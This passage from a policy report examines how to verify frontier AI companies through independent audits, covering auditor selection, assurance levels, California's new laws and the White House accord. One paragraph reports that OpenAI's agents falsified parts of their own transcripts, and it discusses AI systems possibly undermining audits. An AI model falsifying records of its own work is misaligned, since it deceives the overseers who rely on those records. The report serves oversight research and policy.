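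This is strong evidence that who picks the auditor matters even when pay stays the same, and it covers far more cases than the Gujarat experiment. But the Italian study has no equivalent of back-checks. It shows that budgets improved, but this doesn't establish that auditors reported more truthfully, particularly as they also advise the towns. The draw also almost eliminated reappointment, whereas 57 per cent of auditors had previously been reappointed. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could hope for a second, so part of the benefit probably came from removing that hope.

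Evidence from financial auditing in South Korea suggests that the Gujarat result may not hold everywhere. Regulators there have sometimes picked the auditor for particular companies. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no sign that these audits were better. They looked at measures such as the hours auditors worked, how often auditors qualified their opinions, and how often companies just met their earnings targets. These are indirect signs of quality, and the regulators did not pick the companies at random, so the result is weaker evidence than a failed experiment would be. Still, it contradicts the simple view that auditors improve whenever someone other than the company hires them.

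Korea later made the practice routine for many listed companies, which choose their own auditor for six years and then accept the regulator's choice for three. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* (2025), a study of the scheme's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor, but improved at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years. Other research links the scheme to better financial reporting, so its average effect is still disputed.

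One explanation that fits both countries is that a new auditor is less attached to the client but also knows less about it, so switching is worthwhile when the old auditor had become too close to the client. In a newer summary of the Italian results, Vannutelli reports that the reform helped most where auditors had been at the greatest risk of capture, and more when the new auditor had more expertise.

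### Applying the results to AI audits

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design audits of AI, cites the Gujarat experiment as showing that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them. That is true, but the same auditors were also assigned at random, paid higher fees and back-checked, so an AI scheme that copied only the common pool could not count on similar results. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, calls it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would work in other kinds of audit. Duflo and colleagues are more cautious about other sectors, and the Korean results suggest that their caution is justified.

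The evidence on who picks the auditor raises a concern about the audits that AI companies have accepted so far. METR and the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents took no fees, but in both cases the company decided whom to let in. If choosing the auditor matters more than paying it, refusing a fee deals with the smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues propose banning direct financial stakes for lead auditors, but that would not by itself stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

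Companies would keep some influence over a randomly assigned auditor if they could still shape what the auditor examines. In Gujarat, regulations fixed which pollutants to measure and how to report them. By contrast, *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit in which Pymetrics, a seller of AI hiring tools, helped frame the auditors' questions. An auditor with no ties to the company could answer such questions honestly and still miss important problems.

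Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. They worked in Gujarat because two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. A second auditor can check some claims about AI in the same way, by rerunning a benchmark or testing whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet. But as Cotra pointed out, no such instrument exists for claims about the loss of human control. For those claims, a bonus for accuracy would have to reward agreement with another auditor's opinion, and auditors could earn it by giving the answer they expected everyone else to give.

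Even where measurement is possible, this kind of back-check tests honesty and diligence more than method. The colleges followed the same procedures as the auditors, so they could expose an invented reading but not a fault in the procedure. That was enough in Gujarat, where the main problem was auditors making up numbers, but the same kind of check would not have exposed the wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench.

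Planted flaws might help test AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme, proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Somebody overseeing AI auditors could similarly mix models with known flaws into the ones the auditors examine, and pay them partly by how many of those flaws they identify. This would catch an auditor who was barely looking. It would work less well for reviewers inside a company, who would usually know which model was the real one.

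Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier AI model, so random assignment would keep selecting the same few groups. In Italy the benefits came mainly from auditors who lived at least an hour from the town they audited. That kind of distance is hard to find in AI, where evaluators and developers share offices and friends.

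Admitting less experienced auditors would enlarge the pool, but the Italian results suggest that some of the benefit depends on expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. That would suit AI companies, whose systems are complicated, but it would also give auditors more time to grow close to the people they audit.

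## Rules and proposals on who may verify AI companies

In Gujarat, a court had already ordered the audits, so the researchers could concentrate on getting auditors to report truthfully. Legislators and officials are still deciding whether to require audits of AI companies, who may carry them out, and what auditors may see.

Brundage and colleagues published a detailed proposal in January 2026. Several co-authors work for organisations that stand to gain from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. That is a reason to be sceptical of their case for audits, but less of a reason to doubt their account of what audits cannot detect, since those limits make their own work look less valuable.

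### Four levels of assurance

The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

A level 1 audit gives limited assurance about one system. Over a few weeks or months, the auditor queries several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning, tests it with the safety filters off and sees a few internal documents. Otherwise, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. Such an audit can expose a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not a model that the company never mentioned or a safety policy that staff ignore.

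Level 2 takes months. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's internals, samples of the training and testing logs, and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor also interviews staff, reruns some of the company's tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor bases its conclusions mainly on this evidence, but still assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Samples can be unrepresentative even without deception, as the first transcripts OpenAI gave its outside investigators seem to have been.

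At level 3, several accredited auditors work with the company for years. They have full access to every model, may examine any decision, and continuously monitor how the company uses its computing power. The audits depend on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. They should expose most concealment, but might miss it if the company has tampered with the monitoring.

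Level 4 should work even against a well-funded, determined cheater. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Independently selected teams would inspect sites at short notice, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The teams would still have to trust that nobody had found a completely new way to cheat and that well-studied encryption methods had no unknown flaws.

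The proposal recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the leading few. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The largest AI companies could easily afford any of these.

Stating the level would help keep people from mistaking a three-week test of one model for an examination of a whole company. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, with eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, looks closest to level 2. But a level describes how much an auditor saw, and two auditors at the same level could have very different catch rates. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches and give no measured catch rates. Deeper access doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate, as AuditBench showed for tools for examining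 models' internals.

The proposal also asks for teams with "no shared dependencies" only at level 4, but two auditors who use the same judge model can have the same blind spot at any level.

### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

Auditors at the top two levels must be confident that they have seen everything that matters. This is very hard because a small act can have large consequences. For example, an employee might switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a data centre on a USB stick.

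One partial remedy is to account for the company's computing power. If auditors know how much work its chips can do and can verify what most of them were doing, any secret training run could have used only the remaining capacity. Researchers are still developing ways to prove what a chip has been used for.

Secrecy is another obstacle, as it is for arms inspectors, because companies often most want to protect the information that would prove their honesty. Cryptographic methods can let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they are too slow for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which a tester and a developer keep their secrets from each other, but only on small models outside production.

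Auditors must also keep monitoring a system, since the company can change it in moments. They could work inside the company, as METR's team now does at Anthropic. They could also install a device that sends a small, agreed stream of data out of a data centre and cannot carry commands back in.

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They also expected at least a few months to pass before AI systems could undermine an audit with very sophisticated schemes. By July, OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, but the falsifications were too crude to refute the forecast.

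### Ties between auditors and companies

AI companies and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for an undemanding auditor.

METR, AVERI (where Brundage works) and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the result. The standard is useful, but evaluators wrote it for themselves.

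Auditors should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other fields, the usual limit is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Few companies develop frontier AI, so a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below either figure. With six equal clients, it would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each, and it would need ten to bring each share down to 10 per cent. The proposal suggests that AI may need a higher limit. A strict one would favour large accounting firms, which have plenty of other business, over small groups that know the technology better.

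Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. Long ones would exclude many of the few available experts, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as long as somebody else led the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then be only a front for a subcontractor who did all the work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

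Possible sources of funding for audits include insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. Insurers look attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, according to the proposal, insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI products better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An auditor working for an insurer might examine likely lawsuits carefully but barely consider an unlikely catastrophe.

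Even a levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a company with sales of $50 billion, roughly the cost of a level 3 audit. Whoever ran the fund could also choose the auditors, and the evidence from Gujarat and Italy suggests that who chooses them matters at least as much as who pays them. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular model but wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

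### An auditor of auditors

An auditor with no ties to a company can still do poor work, so the proposal calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies.

The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards, accredits auditors, inspects their work, and fines them or withdraws their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. As a private body, it could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change its practices faster.

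Accreditation would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could do limited technical work, so academics could take part while they trained.

To inspect an audit, the board could have another auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring quality by how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These comparisons would identify careless auditors but not a blind spot that two auditors share. Planting flaws for auditors to find would be a better test for shared blind spots.

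Under the proposal, if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. An arbitrator, or eventually the oversight body, would settle disputes over redactions. OpenAI could make those decisions itself in the investigation of its agents.

Auditors have far less money than AI companies and could be sued over an honest finding that hurt a company's share price, so they may turn down the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues also propose some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but warn against going so far that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

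### California's two laws

California has adopted a weaker version of some of these ideas. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, defines these organisations as auditors with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending a designation. The law sets no deadline for designating the first organisation, although Stan reported before the signing that the state would have to certify them by 1 January 2028.

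The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. An organisation "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier may still hope for another contract, and the law doesn't stop companies from choosing their own verifier.

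The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. It may redact these reports, but must describe and justify what it removes and keep the full text for five years. The law has no comparable rules for the audits themselves and doesn't specify what a verifier may see inside a company or publish about it.

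SB 813 has little legal force over developers. It expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Failing to meet one of the framework's standards does not by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

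An earlier version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer with a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Organizations applying to be verifiers would also have audited their own independence from the industry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version. Together, these provisions could have let a lenient verifier protect developers in court. Dropping that combination was sensible, but it also removed the strongest reason for a developer to hire a verifier.

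The scope also narrowed. A mid-2026 version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, covered both assessments against an "advanced safety standard" and checks of compliance with state law. The final definition covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor could correctly confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

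AB 1405 applies to the auditors. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that the register of auditors must open by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of this kind without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a relationship with it could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier versions also required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, whichever came first, but the legislature removed that requirement.

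Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. This process depends on someone noticing a problem, and outsiders will rarely know that an auditor missed something in a company's private records. Routine inspections, like those in the proposal for an auditor of auditors, would be more likely to find such failures.

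Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the California laws, since SB 813 doesn't require it to have an audit and AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

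The accord set no dates. In early December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A safety-monitoring team inside the company, an outside auditor and a public timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls, and an attempt to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

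The pledges are still voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

A company's deadline to hire an auditor comes a month before its deadline to have standards for its controls, so the company and auditor may agree on the scope of the work before anyone knows what the auditor will check. The company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets them without considering whether they are high enough.

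Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and still keep the pledge. Anthropic might be able to name an evaluator it already works with.

Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation. These proposals are reasonable, but Schellman has a commercial interest in them. Qualifications based on cybersecurity or financial auditing would favour established firms over research groups that know more about how models behave. Desai acknowledges that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

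Trump also plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could in principle inspect the auditors' work, but it would need to see their evidence and have staff who could judge it.

### How the arrangements compare

The next table compares the proposal with California's law and the accord.

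| Question | Brundage and colleagues | SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | Open at most levels; independent selection at level 4 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company |
| Who pays? | The company for now; somebody else from level 3 | The company may, at market rates | The company |
| What may the verifier see? | More at each level, up to everything | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |
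| Who may block publication? | The company may redact; an arbitrator settles disputes | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |
| Who checks the verifier? | An independent oversight body | A state agency | No designated body |

When an auditor's rights depend on its contract, the company will have most of the bargaining power because it can hire another auditor. METR got the right to disclose redactions by negotiating for it, but an auditor that was less determined or needed the fee might not have asked.

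Illinois has gone further than California. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. Virginia's HB 797, which the coalition also describes, only calls for a state commission to study how to license auditors and to recommend legislation.

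The federal government has sought access to advanced models for itself. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order signed in June asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations, including after release. Brundage and colleagues explain that signing is voluntary but brings a legal presumption that the company complies with the EU's AI Act. As of January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The requirement depends on whether a company can find qualified assessors, and a company that would rather not be evaluated has little reason to search hard. The EU has some expertise of its own to draw on. Stan notes that it appointed 60 independent experts in June.

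| Rule | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year | Frontier developers |
| EU code of practice | External evaluations, if qualified assessors are available | Companies that sign |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A month of government access before release | Addressed to federal agencies |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | A state commission |

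Of these rules, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo independent audits. Its effect will depend largely on how strictly the state interprets "independent".

### Capture and the shortage of auditors

AI companies may come to control the people who are supposed to check them. California's working groups, which help identify standards, must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the technology, and rivals may object to one another's self-serving suggestions. But all the companies have an interest in cheap, lenient audits.

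Brundage and colleagues would guard against capture by giving their oversight body several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members. These measures would make it harder for any one company or government to control the body. They would do less to keep it from sharing the companies' assumptions, because it would still need people who understand frontier AI, and many of them have worked for or alongside the companies.

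There may also be too few competent auditors. The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside evaluations of frontier AI safety. It suggests recruiting academics and having large professional firms work with specialists.

The shortage matters more for some audits than for others. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Doing an assessment of that size every quarter for each of the accord's six signatories would take 672 person-weeks a year, or about 15 people working full time. The field could probably manage that. But METR's assessment examined only how fast research was moving at one company, and covering misuse, security and misalignment as well would take several times as many people. Continuous monitoring at level 3 would take even more, and fewer people would qualify if auditors must have no recent ties to the company.

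The California Chamber of Commerce thought it premature to regulate AI auditors. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, its representative said that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without such standards would "breed distrust". The Transparency Coalition's chief executive, who supported the bill, testified that registered auditors could provide the kind of public confidence that businesses get from audited accounts.

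The Chamber has a point, because a place on an official register could make a poor auditor look competent. The final timetable reduces that risk somewhat, because the register opens in 2029, two years later than in an earlier draft and a year after the criteria under SB 813 are due. But those criteria are for designated verification organisations, and an auditor can register without becoming one.

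The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept audits done for similar regimes, where practicable. That should save companies from paying for the same work twice. But if every state relied on the same audit, a mistake in it would affect all of them.

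### Audits that new models overtake

An audit can be out of date before anyone reads it. Between March and October 2026, Anthropic's main series of models went from Opus 4.6, the subject of METR's spring reviews, to Opus 5.5. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could easily miss several releases. An auditor could also comply with the White House accord and still report on a model the company had already replaced.

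Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major training run, release or incident when it happens, and use automated tools to monitor the behaviour of systems in use. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until an auditor had reviewed the change.

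A certificate that lapses when the system changes materially is better than one that lasts a fixed year, but somebody has to decide which changes are material, and the field has no agreed test. A gradual change in behaviour is much harder to notice than a new version number, and if an automated monitor misses it, the certificate will stay in force. If the rule is too sensitive, auditors will spend their time reviewing harmless updates.

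Stating the conditions would still matter for verdicts like METR's in October, which depended mainly on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models. Under the proposal, that verdict would lapse once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.
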